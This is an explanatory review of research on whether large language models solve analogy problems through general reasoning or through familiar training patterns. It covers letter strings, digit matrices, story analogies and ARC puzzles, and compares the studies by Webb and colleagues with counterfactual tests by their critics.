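# Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models: Do Newer Models Solve Unfamiliar Problems Better?

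## Analogy problems and how language models are tested on them

Analogical reasoning is the ability to notice that two situations share a relation and to use what is true of one to work out something about the other. For example, a person might complete "horse is to donkey as wolf is to" with "fox", because a fox relates to a wolf roughly as a donkey relates to a horse. Psychologists call the known case the source (or base) and the new case the target. They have used such puzzles to study intelligence for about a century because scores on them correlate with fluid intelligence, the capacity to reason about unfamiliar problems.

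A large language model is a program that learns from a large body of text to predict what comes next. Since 2022, researchers have argued over whether these models solve analogies through a general capacity for abstraction or by relying on patterns close to their training text. Much of the argument is about test design, including which problems the models are given, in what form, and which answers count as correct.

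### Relations, not resemblance

The best-known theory of analogy is structure-mapping, which the psychologist Dedre Gentner set out in *Structure-Mapping* (1983). She divided what people know about a situation into objects, attributes and relations. An attribute describes one object, such as the sun being yellow, while a relation connects two or more, such as the planet revolving around the sun. In her theory, a person understands an analogy by matching the objects of the source with those of the target, discarding the attributes, and trying to apply the relations to the target. Someone told that the hydrogen atom is like the solar system therefore concludes that the electron revolves around the nucleus, not that the nucleus is yellow. Gentner also points out that 3:6::2:4 is no better an analogy than 3:6::200:400, even though 3 has more in common with 2 than with 200.

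Some relations don't carry over either. The sun is both more massive and hotter than a planet, and these two relations have the same form, but only the one about mass applies to the atom. Gentner explains this by systematicity, her term for people's preference for relations that belong to a system connected by higher-order relations (relations between relations, such as "causes"). Mass belongs to a system with distance, attraction and orbit, so if the planet were the heavier body, the sun would orbit it. Temperature isn't connected to the others in this way.

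Gentner (2025), in the encyclopedia entry *Analogy*, defines analogy as one system of relations that holds across different sets of elements, whether or not the elements resemble each other. Test designers can use this definition by offering a wrong answer that looks like the source and a right answer that doesn't. A solver that works from relations should pick the right one.

Gentner's mapping rules also don't explain how to produce the description of objects and relations that they start from. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell built a program called Copycat largely to study that step. In their standard puzzle, described in Hofstadter and Mitchell (1995), *The Copycat Project*, abc changes to abd, and the solver must change ijk "in the same way". Almost everyone answers ijl, because they see the change as "replace the rightmost letter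 by the next one in the alphabet". But ijd also follows a rule (replace the rightmost letter by d), and so does leaving ijk unchanged (replace every c by d, since ijk has no c).

These answers are logically possible, but people find them worse. Mitchell (2001), in *Analogy-Making as a Complex Adaptive System*, joked that anyone who truly preferred ijd would probably have been eaten by tigers in the Pleistocene.

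Small changes to the target make the description harder to find. If abc becomes abd, the literal rule turns iijjkk into iijjkl, but most people treat each pair as a unit and answer iijjll. The literal rule fails on xyz because z has no successor and Copycat's alphabet does not wrap around to a. Some people notice that xyz sits at the end of the alphabet just as abc sits at the beginning, so they swap "rightmost" for "leftmost" and "successor" for "predecessor" and answer wyz. Hofstadter and Mitchell call these swaps slippages and consider them central to analogy.

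*The Copycat Project* (Hofstadter, 1984), an earlier memo with the same title, explains the choice of letters by comparing the alphabet to an ideal gas, which never occurs in the real world but isolates the properties that matter. "Successor" stands in for any relation, such as "parent of" or "employed by". The designers also removed nearly everything people know about letters, including their shapes, their sounds, the words they spell and their numbered positions. A language model is not restricted in this way, because its training text contains the ordinary alphabet innumerable times, and much of the later dispute comes from this.

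### Five kinds of problem

**Letter strings.** Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, adapted Hofstadter and Mitchell's format for language models. In a simple item, a b c d becomes a b c e, and the solver must change i j k l in the same way, giving i j k m. Their set has six transformations: extend the sequence, replace the last letter with its successor, replace the first with its predecessor, remove a repeated letter, correct a wrong letter, and sort the sequence. The target may also differ from the source by running backwards, doubling its letters, using numbers instead of letters, or having a larger interval, meaning that successive letters are further apart in the alphabet. With an interval of two, i k m o extends to i k m o q. Copycat, which represented only immediate neighbours in the alphabet, had no puzzles with larger intervals.

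**Digit matrices.** Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test from the 1930s, show a three-by-three array of shapes with one cell missing. Webb and colleagues wrote a version in digits so that a model without vision could attempt it. A puzzle built by their rules looks like this:

| Left column | Middle column | Right column |
|---|---|---|
| 8 2 | 5 9 | 6 1 |
| 7 9 | 4 1 | 5 2 |
| 6 1 | 3 2 | ? |

The first digit in each cell falls by one down each column. The second digit is always 1, 2 or 9, and each appears once per row. So the missing cell is 4 9. Other matrices combine up to five such rules, or apply a logical rule, such as one column containing every digit found in either of the other two.

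**Word analogies** have four terms, as in "Vegetable is to cabbage as insect is to what, beetle or frog?" The answer is beetle, because a cabbage is a kind of vegetable and a beetle is a kind of insect. A frog is associated with insects but isn't one.

**Story analogies.** The solver reads a short source story and picks which of two other stories matches it. In one source that Webb and colleagues took from earlier work by Gentner, a hunter shoots at a hawk named Karla and misses because the arrows have no feathers. Karla gives the hunter some feathers, and the grateful hunter promises never to shoot at hawks again. Both candidate stories are about Zerdia, a country that makes superb computers and has a warlike neighbour. In the first, the neighbour's badly aimed attack fails, Zerdia offers to sell it computers, and the neighbour promises peace. In the second, Zerdia sells the neighbour a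 computer to secure peace, and the neighbour attacks anyway, using missiles guided by the computer. Both contain an attack, a transfer and a promise, but the first is correct because only it keeps the source's causal chain. The item tests for what Gentner calls systematicity. In an easier version, an eagle takes the hawk's place in the candidate stories, so the characters match as well.

**ARC puzzles.** The AI researcher François Chollet introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured input and output grids, and the solver must infer the rule and draw the output for a new input. Grids run up to 30 by 30 cells with ten possible colours, which the files encode as digits. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide* includes a toy example with two-by-two grids. The first input has a 1 in one corner and 0s elsewhere, and its output is all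 1s. The other two pairs follow the same pattern with a 4 and a 6. The test input has a single 8, in a corner that none of the examples used, and the answer is a grid of four 8s. Real puzzles are much harder, and later versions are harder still.

All five formats provide the source. Outside a test, a person usually has to think of the source first, a step psychologists call retrieval. Gentner's 2025 entry reports that people are bad at retrieval unless the two cases also look alike on the surface.

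### Putting a problem to a model

A tester gives the model a text prompt and reads what the model writes next. For the digit matrices, Webb and colleagues typed the array up to the opening bracket of the last cell and left OpenAI's GPT-3 to fill in that cell. For letter strings, they added the line "Let's try to complete the pattern:" at the top.

Both tests were zero-shot, meaning that the model had no training on the task and no solved practice items in the prompt. Every analogy includes a solved case, its source, but this does not count as a practice item. An ARC puzzle with three example pairs can therefore still count as zero-shot, as long as the prompt contains no other puzzles with their answers.

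Test results depend a great deal on whether the model may reason before it answers. Webb and colleagues capped GPT-3's output at ten tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one) for the matrices, which left little room for anything but the answer. A tester can instead ask the model to reason step by step, which is called chain-of-thought prompting. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (2026), in its review of earlier work, describes a further variant in which the model writes its own relevant example before it attempts the target problem.

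Newer models often need no such request. A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through intermediate steps before it answers, and many have a reasoning-effort setting that controls how much of this work they do. A score therefore applies to a model at a particular setting. Long, Xu and Parhi (2026), in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, ran OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at low, medium and high effort, but ran four models from other companies only at the default setting. They point out that computing budgets were not matched, so their ranking compares configurations and can't separate the effect of the model from that of its budget. The effort label is also only a rough guide to how much work a model does, since GPT-5.4 took less time per problem at medium effort than at low.

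A harness is the software around a model in a test, which controls what the model remembers and what tools it can use. The ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit that runs the ARC tests, does not let models run code by default and never lets them search the web, since a search could leak its secret puzzles. In the first two versions of the tests, the model gets a puzzle and returns a grid, with no harness. The third version is interactive, so it requires a harness, and the foundation labels each result with the harness used.

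### What counts as right

Exact match, the strictest scoring rule, requires the answer to be identical to the key. Guessing almost never works because there are so many possible answers. On an ARC grid, every cell must be correct, so a solver who gets three of the four 8s in the toy puzzle scores zero. Some developers also track the percentage of correct cells to see whether they are getting closer to a solution.

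Petersen, Stevenson and van der Plas (2025), in *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning*, point out that exact-match scoring marks a solver wrong for applying a literal but valid rule, such as replacing the last letter with d to get ijd. A letter-string score therefore partly measures agreement with the description most people prefer. Hofstadter and Mitchell would say that this preference is the interesting part, and it is fair to want models to share it. But answering ijd is a different kind of failure from answering with a random string, and a percentage score alone doesn't show which kind occurred.

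Multiple-choice questions avoid that problem but create others. Random guessing scores 50% on a word analogy with two options, 20% on one with five, and 12.5% on a digit matrix with eight. The procedure can also differ between people and models. Webb and colleagues showed people all the options together. They gave GPT-3 the matrix or word analogy with one option attached at a time, so it never compared the options side by side, and they counted the option it assigned the highest probability as its answer.

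Tests also differ in how many attempts they allow. The letter-string studies allow one answer. Under ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* rules, a solver submits two grids for each test input and earns the point if either is correct. A second attempt is sensible for puzzles that can be read two ways, and it also helps solvers who are unsure. A solver whose attempts each had an independent 50% chance of being correct would average 75% with two.

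Most studies compare models with people, so it matters who those people are. For the matrices, Webb and colleagues recruited 43 undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles, who took part for course credit. They excluded three who got nearly everything wrong with apparently random answers, which is reasonable but raises the human average. Unlike GPT-3, the students received instructions and an example problem first. Long and colleagues tested no people and used a human average from an earlier study as a reference point.

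ARC Prize tries to test people and models using the same procedure. In its best-known human result, reported in the *ARC AGI 2* repository, at least two people solved each evaluation puzzle within two attempts. This shows that every puzzle is humanly solvable, but not that a typical person would solve them all.

### Four meanings of "novel"

Everybody in this debate wants to know whether models can solve novel problems, and they don't all mean the same thing by it.

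In the weakest sense, a problem is unfamiliar if it is a new item of a familiar kind, such as the successor puzzle with a combination of letters the model hasn't seen. The ordinary alphabet contains only 23 runs of four consecutive letters, so few combinations could be new to the model.

An unfamiliar analogy problem can use new symbols, or old symbols in a new order, while keeping the same rule. The main example is the shuffled alphabet, where the prompt gives the letters in an arbitrary order. If the order is m, q, a, t, z, then m q a extends to m q a t. Solving this should require the concept of "next", because having memorised that d follows c doesn't help.

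An analogy problem can require a new rule. Every ARC puzzle has its own, and *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) explains that the solver must infer it from example pairs, typically two to five. The rules aren't entirely new, though, because the designers build them from basic notions like objects, numbers and geometry.

A problem can also be unfamiliar because its format is new. Webb and colleagues argued that GPT-3 could never have seen problems like the digit matrices, because they had invented the task. The layout was new, but the rules deliberately copy those of Raven's test, which psychologists have written about for decades. Solving the matrices is good evidence that a model can handle an unfamiliar presentation, but much weaker evidence that it can discover an unfamiliar rule.

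The difference matters when interpreting results, because someone who thinks that models rely on familiar patterns can accept high scores on new items and still expect models to struggle with new symbols or new rules.

Test problems can also stop being new to models once they are published. Webb and colleagues put their problem sets online, so any model trained later may have learned from them. Contamination, the presence of test problems or close variants of them in a model's training data, is a particular problem for comparisons over time, because an old test has had more chances to enter a newer model's training data.

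To guard against leaks, ARC Prize publishes some puzzles and withholds others. It tests commercial models on a "semi-private" set, so called because the puzzles must be sent to the companies' servers. It requires the companies not to keep the data, and it releases a new version of the test roughly every year. It also tracks the gap between scores on public and semi-private puzzles, because a narrowing gap can mean that the semi-private puzzles have leaked. However, the gap also narrows when a model gets good enough to solve nearly everything in both sets.

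### Scores and abilities

Performance, the score a system gets on a test, differs from competence, the general ability the test is meant to measure. A system can have the ability and still score poorly, or it can score well without the ability because its training data was contaminated or it found a shortcut. Long and colleagues, who used one shuffled alphabet and six transformations, warn against taking strong results on their benchmark as evidence of general reasoning ability. They add that accuracy doesn't show how a model reached its answers.

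A system can also have the ability being tested and still score badly because of some other feature of the test. Webb and colleagues found that GPT-3 did worse on letter-string problems when they removed the one-line introduction or wrote the puzzle as an ordinary sentence, even though its training and the rules it had to find stayed the same.

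## The case that large models acquired a general ability to reason by analogy

In December 2022 Webb and colleagues, three psychologists at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), released the study that started the current argument. They gave four kinds of analogy problem to GPT-3 and to people, and GPT-3 did about as well as or better than the average person on three of them. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the study in July 2023. Webb and colleagues concluded that models like GPT-3 have an "emergent" ability to solve analogy problems without being trained on them.

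"GPT-3" here means text-davinci-003, the newest version at the time. Its base model has 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and was trained on more than 400 billion tokens of text. GPT-3 is weak by today's standards, so its scores are little evidence of what current models can do. The scores matter because both sides still base arguments on them.

| Task | Problems given to GPT-3 | People | Result |
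|---|---|---|---|
| Digit matrices | 1,280 | 40 students | GPT-3 ahead |
| Letter strings | 1,200 | 57 students | GPT-3 ahead |
| Word analogies (four sets) | 774 | Scores from earlier studies | GPT-3 level or ahead on three sets, slightly behind on one |
| Story analogies | 72 | 54 students | Students ahead |

### Digit matrices

The digit matrices carry much of the argument's weight, because Webb and colleagues invented the format for this study. This three-rule problem has the same structure as one of theirs:

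| Left column | Middle column | Right column |
|---|---|---|
| 6 1 4 | 3 1 7 | 9 1 2 |
| 3 8 2 | 9 8 4 | 6 8 7 |
| 9 5 7 | 6 5 2 | ? |

Each digit position in a cell follows its own rule. The first digits in every row are 6, 3 and 9 in some order, and the bottom row already has 9 and 6, so the missing one is 3. The second digit stays the same along a row, which gives 5. The third digits are always 4, 7 and 2, which gives 4, so the answer is 3 5 4.

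Other matrices use a logical rule. In one, the middle cell of each row contains all the digits from the cells on either side. The top row is [7] [7 4] [4], and the second is [9 7] [9 7 4 8] [4 8]. The bottom row starts with [9] [9 8], so the last cell is [8]. Webb and colleagues also made versions with the digits shuffled inside each cell, which makes the same rule harder to spot.

Ober's UCLA press release about the study, *GPT-3 can reason about as well as a college student*, gives overall scores of 80% for GPT-3 and just below 60% for the students. The students' scores varied a lot, and one student got every problem right.

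Many of the same features also made problems harder for both GPT-3 and the students. Both did worse on two-rule problems when one of the rules was a progression (digits rising or falling by a fixed step), on three-rule problems when the rules were all different, and on logic problems when the digits were shuffled. But across the 32 problem subtypes, the correlation between GPT-3's accuracy and the students' was only 0.39, so one accounts for about 15% of the variation in the other. The effects were also much larger for GPT-3. Shuffling the digits in a logic problem cut the odds of a correct answer roughly in half for the students and by about 94% for GPT-3.

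A second experiment gives better evidence that GPT-3 is similar to people on these problems. Webb and colleagues gave 47 other students and GPT-3 the matrices in order of difficulty, from one rule up to five, and kept GPT-3's earlier problems and answers in its prompt. Accuracy barely fell for either, even at five rules. But both did worse on progressions that came right after problems in which the same three digits recur in every row. Webb and colleagues think both were still applying the earlier rule. It's more surprising for a model to share this specific mistake with people than to share their general difficulty with complicated problems.

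### Letter strings, and an item about temperature

GPT-3 also beat the students on letter strings, but mainly on the simplest items, where the target differs from the source only in its letters. Webb and colleagues call each further difference a generalization, and the hardest items have three. In one, a b c d becomes a b c e, and the solver must make the same change to a string in which l, k, j and i each appear twice, with an x before every letter. The solver has to ignore the x's, treat each pair of letters as a unit and go backwards through the alphabet. Each added generalization cut GPT-3's odds of success by about half and the students' by about a third.

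Here GPT-3's accuracy matched the students' much more closely, with a correlation of 0.7 across 41 kinds of problem. Most of the 252 possible kinds had too few answers to compare. When Webb and colleagues dropped the introductory line or wrote the problem as a sentence, GPT-3 scored lower but still within the students' normal range, and it still had trouble with the same kinds of problem.

GPT-3's letter-string score looks more secure than its lead over people. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, reran the letter-string test and got similar results for GPT-3. But their paid online participants did better than the UCLA students on the simplest problems, where GPT-3 had gained most of its lead. De Varda, Saponaro and Marelli (2025), in *A Replication with Open-weights Alternatives*, repeated three of the experiments with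 Mixtral-8x7B, a model that anyone can download. They confirmed the matrix and story results, but Mixtral did not beat people on letter strings.

The most interesting items apply the rule outside the alphabet, as in "p q r : p q s :: cold cool warm : ?" In the source, the last letter changes to the next one in the alphabet. The target's words are ordered from colder to hotter, so "warm" changes to "hot" and the answer is "cold cool hot".

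The solver has to work out the rule from the letters, then apply it using knowledge of temperature. Knowing that "hot" follows "warm" isn't enough, because if p q r had become p q r s instead, the right answer for the same three words would have been "cold cool warm hot". Merely seeing the four temperature words together many times would give a model no reason to drop "warm".

GPT-3 did well on these items, though less evenly across the transformations. Webb and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had an abstract notion of "next" that works outside the alphabet. This is probably the study's best evidence for a general ability, but it would be stronger with more variety, because all 200 items draw on five sequences: the temperature words, love to hate, jack to ace, penny to quarter and second to day.

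### Word analogies and stories

The four sets of word analogies covered relations such as category, function, cause and opposite. The largest had 374 questions from the SAT, the American college entrance exam, and GPT-3 beat the estimated average for high-school students. It scored slightly lower than people on another set, of 120 items, which included distant pairs such as "diesel is to fuel as bed is to furniture". Both GPT-3 and people did worse on the distant pairs.

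The people in these comparisons took the tests in earlier studies, under different conditions from GPT-3. Word analogies are also the least novel of the four tasks, because relations between common words appear throughout the training text.

The students clearly beat GPT-3 only on the story task. GPT-3 read 18 source stories. For each one, it chose between two candidates with similar characters (a near analogy) and between two from a different setting (a far analogy), with each pair shown in both orders. The p-values Webb and colleagues report correspond to 27 correct out of 36 on the near analogies and 24 out of 36 on the far ones. Guessing would get about 18, and 24 is not reliably better than that. Of the 54 students, 15 chose the right story every time.

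Webb and colleagues then typed the same 72 comparisons into ChatGPT running GPT-4. It was nearly perfect on the near analogies. On the far analogies, its p-value corresponds to 27 correct out of 36, three more than GPT-3. The researchers predicted from this that larger models would become more sensitive to causal relations. The gain on near analogies is large enough to take seriously, but three more correct answers on the far analogies, where each pair appears twice, are very weak evidence.

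GPT-4's explanations were more impressive than its far-analogy score. In one source story, William, a hospital patient, daydreams instead of cleaning his room. A nurse offers him gingerbread if he passes the inspection, but he has run out of time. In both candidate stories, a student named Karen fails to earn a trip to Hawaii. In the first she is too far behind to catch up, and in the second she keeps daydreaming after her father makes the offer. GPT-4 chose the first and pointed out that the cause of failure is different in the second.

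### Using an analogy to solve a problem

People mostly use analogies to achieve some goal, so Webb and colleagues also informally tested this use. The best-known test came from a 1980 study that Holyoak co-wrote. A doctor must destroy a tumour with rays, but rays strong enough to kill it will also destroy the healthy tissue on the way. The intended solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. Few people think of this unaided, but more do after reading about a general who can't send his whole army down one mined road to a fortress, so he splits it into small groups that converge there.

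Without a story to draw on, GPT-3 suggested placing a radioactive source in or near the tumour, which is a real treatment but not the intended answer. After the general's story, it proposed aiming converging rays at the tumour. When asked, it matched the general to the doctor, the army to the rays and the dictator to the tumour. It also found the intended answer after a story about repairing a lightbulb with several weak lasers.

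Webb and colleagues then put the general's story between two irrelevant ones. GPT-3 went back to the radioactive source and proposed converging rays again only after a hint that one of the stories might help. People in the 1980 study showed the same pattern.

These are single conversations, not scored experiments. GPT-3 could also name the year and journal of the original study, and although Webb and colleagues found no sign that it had memorised the analogy, they advise caution. Doctors treat tumours with converging beams, so the idea was very likely in GPT-3's training text. The story may have prompted GPT-3 to retrieve a solution it had already learned, though much of the help people get from analogies is of this kind too.

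GPT-3 failed at a problem that children can often solve. Someone sitting at a table must move gumballs from a near bowl to one out of reach, using things like a walking cane, a sheet of heavy paper, a cardboard tube, scissors and string. GPT-3 proposed taping paper to the tube, tying the tube to the cane and pulling, but didn't sensibly explain how the gumballs would get into the other bowl.

After a story about a genie who uses a magic staff to pull a new bottle next to an old one, many children use the cane to pull the far bowl closer. The story did not help GPT-3. After a second story, in which the genie rolls a magic carpet into a tube, GPT-3 did propose rolling up the paper, but it unnecessarily proposed cutting the paper in half first.

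Webb and colleagues attribute GPT-3's failure to poor physical reasoning rather than poor analogy. When asked, GPT-3 could say that the bowls corresponded to the bottles and the gumballs to the genie's jewels, and it had also failed the task when given no story. Their explanation is reasonable in this case, but the general approach is risky. If successes count as evidence of analogical ability and failures are blamed on some other skill, it becomes hard to say what result would count against the claim. The explanation needs a separate test of the other skill, which Webb and colleagues later tried to provide when they blamed GPT-4's trouble with shuffled alphabets on counting.

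### Did later versions do better?

The study's supplement compares four versions of GPT-3 that descend from the same base model. The oldest, davinci, learned only from web text. OpenAI trained code-davinci-002 further on public computer code, then trained text-davinci-002 on example prompts and responses. For text-davinci-003, it added reinforcement learning from human feedback, which makes a model more likely to give answers that people rate highly.

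The newest version did best overall, but performance did not improve steadily from one version to the next. Code-davinci-002 was good at matrices and letter strings but close to chance on word analogies, where the older davinci did fairly well. Since these four versions share a base model, the differences between them probably come from extra training, not size. Ober quotes Holyoak saying that a model of analogy built by the UCLA group had been the best at these problems until the GPT-3 upgrade of December 2022.

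Webb and colleagues think that code helped because it is also full of short strings in regular patterns. If training on code made GPT-3 better at digit matrices, the sceptics are partly right, because the matrices were more like its training data than their new format made them appear. But a model that applies patterns learned from code to a kind of puzzle it has never seen is still generalizing to some extent.

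Lewis and Mitchell found that the newer GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored slightly lower than GPT-3 on the original letter-string problems. They suggest that OpenAI's later tuning may have made the newer models less suited to a prompt that only asks for the next piece of text.

### The argument

Put together, the case runs like this:

1. GPT-3 had no direct training on these tasks and saw no solved practice items.
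2. Webb and colleagues wrote the digit matrices and the letter strings from scratch, so GPT-3 can't have memorised the answers.
3. GPT-3 made errors like people's and found similar problems hard.
4. So copying from the training text can't explain the results, and GPT-3 must have some general ability to find a relation and reuse it.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) explain the second step in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, a reply to critics. They say it is "simply not plausible" that items like the temperature one, or close variants, were already online. They also point out that the digit matrices put the digits 1 to 9 in unusual orders, much as a shuffled alphabet reorders letters.

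The first two steps are sound within their limits. To check whether GPT-3 had memorised the older materials, Webb and colleagues also gave it the first half of word analogies and the openings of stories, and it did not reproduce the rest. This check is weaker than writing new problems, because a model can benefit from text that it can't recite.

The third step is weaker than it looks, because a problem with more rules is harder for almost any solver, including one that works by resemblance to familiar patterns. The mistakes that depended on the order of the problems are stronger evidence. So is GPT-3's need for a hint in the tumour problem, though the hint result comes from a handful of conversations.

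Success on digit matrices is not enough to show a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues argued that it shows a core capacity for analogy, because people who do well on one kind of analogy tend to do well on others. But in their 2024 reply, they write that there is no particular reason to expect abilities that go together in people to go together in artificial systems. They use this to explain why a model might fail at counting and still be good at analogy. It applies equally to a model that is good at digit matrices and bad at something else.

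Still, the argument rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that GPT-3 was looking up stored answers. Critics make the more serious claim that GPT-3 relied on patterns close to its training text, and new problems in the ordinary alphabet can't show whether they are right.

### What "emergent" means here

Webb and colleagues call the ability emergent because GPT-3 acquired it while being trained only to predict the next token. Their explanation is that human writing is full of analogies, so a system that predicts it well probably has to handle them.

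Other researchers use "emergent" for an ability that small models lack and large ones have. The study doesn't test for this because it doesn't compare models that differ only in size. GPT-4's better scores on the story problems fit the idea, but OpenAI had disclosed very little about how GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.

The study also doesn't show that GPT-3 reasons the way people do, and Webb and colleagues don't claim that it does. They suggest that it may have developed mechanisms like ours, or that it may solve a whole matrix at once, where a person would break it into parts. They couldn't tell which because they had no access to the model's internals.

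Webb and colleagues acknowledge two other limits. GPT-3 has no lasting memory of particular events, so it can't search its past for a helpful source. After using the general's story to solve the tumour problem, it returned to the answer it had given before once the story was no longer in the prompt. It also can't serve as a model of how children learn to reason by analogy, because its training text was written by people and contains far more language than any child hears. They call its ability "fundamentally parasitic on natural human intelligence".

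## The case that models depend on familiar material

Critics of Webb and colleagues mostly accept GPT-3's scores but dispute what those scores measure. They change the parts of a problem that shouldn't matter, keep the relation the same, and check whether the score drops. Someone who understands "replace the last letter with the next one" can apply that rule to any ordered list they can see, but a solver that relies on the alphabetical sequences in its training text will do well with the ordinary alphabet and worse with a new one.

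Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, call such altered problems counterfactual tasks, such as arithmetic in base 9, where 7 + 5 = 13. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Anthropic's Claude and Google's PaLM-2. The models scored above chance on most of the altered tasks but worse than on the ordinary versions. They concluded that the models had some general ability but also relied on procedures that work only under the usual conditions.

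To show that models depend on familiar material, researchers need to compare them with people, because changing a problem may make it harder for everyone. They also need evidence that the model understood the new version. They get this from a comprehension check, a much easier question about the changed conditions, such as which letter comes after q in the new alphabet.

### A new alphabet and longer steps

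In January 2023, soon after Webb and colleagues released their study, Mitchell published some letter puzzles that GPT-3 got wrong. Hodel and West (2023) ran a more systematic test in *Response*, using the simplest kind of letter string.

They made two changes. The first increased the interval from one to two, so a b c d becomes a b c f and i j k l should become i j k n. The second replaced the ordinary alphabet with a shuffled one, listed in full in the prompt. Its first eight letters are x y l k w b f z, and the next six are t n j r q a. With both changes, x y l k becomes x y l b, because b comes two places after k. The same rule turns t n j r into t n j a.

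GPT-3 attempted 50 problems of each type, and 121 undergraduates attempted 18 each. The students did about as well on the altered problems as on the originals. With both changes in place, GPT-3 got fewer than 10% right on four of the six transformations: extending the sequence, successor, predecessor and correcting a wrong letter. It held up on removing a repeated letter, probably because that requires no new letter. (On sorting, Hodel and West's text reports a score near the original and one of their captions reports a significant fall.)

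Their comprehension check is weak. They gave GPT-3 the same analogy problems with the alphabet shuffled and the interval still set to one, and they counted it as able to process the new alphabet because it kept at least 30% of its original accuracy on all but the predecessor problems. But a model that loses up to 70% of its accuracy may well be having trouble reading the shuffled alphabet. Because the check also uses analogies, its results can't show whether the errors come from misreading the alphabet or from difficulty with analogy.

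Hodel and West also object to the term "zero-shot". In the published peer-review file, Webb and colleagues acknowledged that GPT-3 might have trained on other letter-string puzzles, since a number of webpages discuss them. ChatGPT produced Copycat problems when Hodel and West asked for an example, but they call this evidence circumstantial because ChatGPT trained on more data than GPT-3. They also offer another reason why GPT-3 and people might find the same problems hard. If people struggle with complex problems, they write down fewer solutions to them, so a model has fewer to learn from.

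They use the students' scores only to check that the altered problems are fair. Adults would also beat children on these puzzles, and nobody would conclude that children can't reason by analogy. The check mattered because Webb had expected the changes to make the problems much harder for people too.

### Symbols in place of letters

Hodel and West used a single shuffled alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*, moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters out of place, with seven alphabets at each level. They also made two alphabets from ten non-letter symbols. For example, if the order is # ! & % + and # ! & becomes # ! %, then ! & % should become ! & +. They gave these puzzles to 136 people online and to GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

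Their fuller study, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in GPT Models*, appeared in a journal in February 2025. The preprint's title had "Large Language Models" instead of "GPT Models", so the final version makes a narrower claim. The published study has 263 participants for the letter strings and adds problems with one to three generalizations, the extra differences between source and target that Webb and colleagues had introduced. It reuses the 2024 scores for the simple problems, so the two papers are not independent evidence on those problems.

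| Solver | Simple problems | One generalization | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 75% | 36% | 32% | 26% |
| GPT-3 | 49% | 33% | 19% | 16% |
| GPT-3.5 | 35% | 18% | 13% | 8% |
| GPT-4 | 45% | 27% | 22% | 20% |

These figures average over all the alphabets, and about a fifth of the simple problems used the ordinary one. (GPT-3's score for one generalization leaves out the symbol alphabets because OpenAI had withdrawn the model by then.) The averages could therefore differ even if nobody's score fell on less familiar alphabets, so the evidence about robustness is how scores changed from one alphabet to the next. On simple problems, people's accuracy stayed roughly level from the ordinary alphabet to symbols. All three models got worse as the alphabet became less familiar, and they dropped most on symbols, though each model saw only 40 simple symbol problems.

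The contrast is weaker on harder problems. With three generalizations, people and models did badly on every alphabet, so their scores had little room to fall on the unfamiliar ones. People's accuracy also dropped substantially on symbol problems with a single generalization, which suggests that people can struggle too when a problem is complicated and its symbols are strange.

Lewis and Mitchell then sorted a sample of wrong answers, about 160 each from GPT-3 and GPT-4 and 184 from people. Among people's mistakes, 39% fitted some other valid rule, such as a literal one, compared with 22% of GPT-4's and 6% of GPT-3's. The models also made mistakes that people very rarely made, including continuing the string in the ordinary alphabet when the prompt had given a different one. That mistake is the most direct sign of reliance on familiar material in either study, but Lewis and Mitchell don't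 report how often it happened.

### Moving the blank

Lewis and Mitchell altered the digit matrices in two ways. One version put the missing cell in a random position instead of always at the bottom right. For instance, if the top-left cell is missing and the rows are otherwise 3 4, 3 4 5, and 4 5 6, the answer is 2. The other version replaced the digits with symbols and left out the progression problems, since symbols have no natural order.

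They tested 301 people, who each saw only one version, and the June 2023 releases of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

| Solver | Original | Blank moved | Symbols for digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 72% | 77% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5 | 81% | 48% | 79% |
| GPT-4 | 81% | 48% | 79% |

Both models beat people on the original problems but did far worse than people when the blank was moved, even though the rules, the digits and the amount of information stayed the same. People did slightly better with the blank moved, although a different group of people took that version.

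Nothing like this happened with symbols. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 lost about two points, and even that loss is hard to interpret because the progression problems were missing. If unfamiliar characters were enough to cause errors, as the letter strings might suggest, these scores should have dropped a lot. Matrices without progressions only require noticing which symbols are the same and which differ, whereas most of the letter-string rules require knowing what comes next. Unfamiliar symbols therefore seem to lower the models' scores mainly when the order of the symbols matters.

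### Reordered and reworded stories

Lewis and Mitchell reanalyzed Webb and colleagues' data on story analogies and found that GPT-4's accuracy depended on whether the correct story came first. GPT-4 chose the correct story 16 times out of 18 when it came first and 11 times out of 18 when it came second. Lewis and Mitchell reran the test with the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which got 18 out of 18 with the correct story first and 13 with it second. They also gave the test to 245 people, who solved six problems each and got 78% right in both orders.

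Over both orders, GPT-4 scored 86%, above the human average. A solver that often sees the analogy would still produce this pattern if it strongly preferred the first story. If GPT-4 recognised 13 of the 18 analogies and chose the first story whenever it was unsure, it would score exactly 18 when the correct story came first and 13 when it came second. On that reading, GPT-4 understood most of the stories, but its perfect score in one order overstated its ability.

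Lewis and Mitchell also suspected that the story problems could be solved by a shortcut. In one source story, a mule sees some pears, suspects that they are rotten and wants to get some to find out, but can't reach them. In the correct match, a girl suspects that some records are bad and wants to buy them to find out, but can't afford them. In the wrong match, she wants the records, can't afford them, and then decides that they are probably boring. The two matches are meant to differ only in causal order, but the correct one also follows the mule's story almost sentence by sentence, so a solver could choose it by matching sentences.

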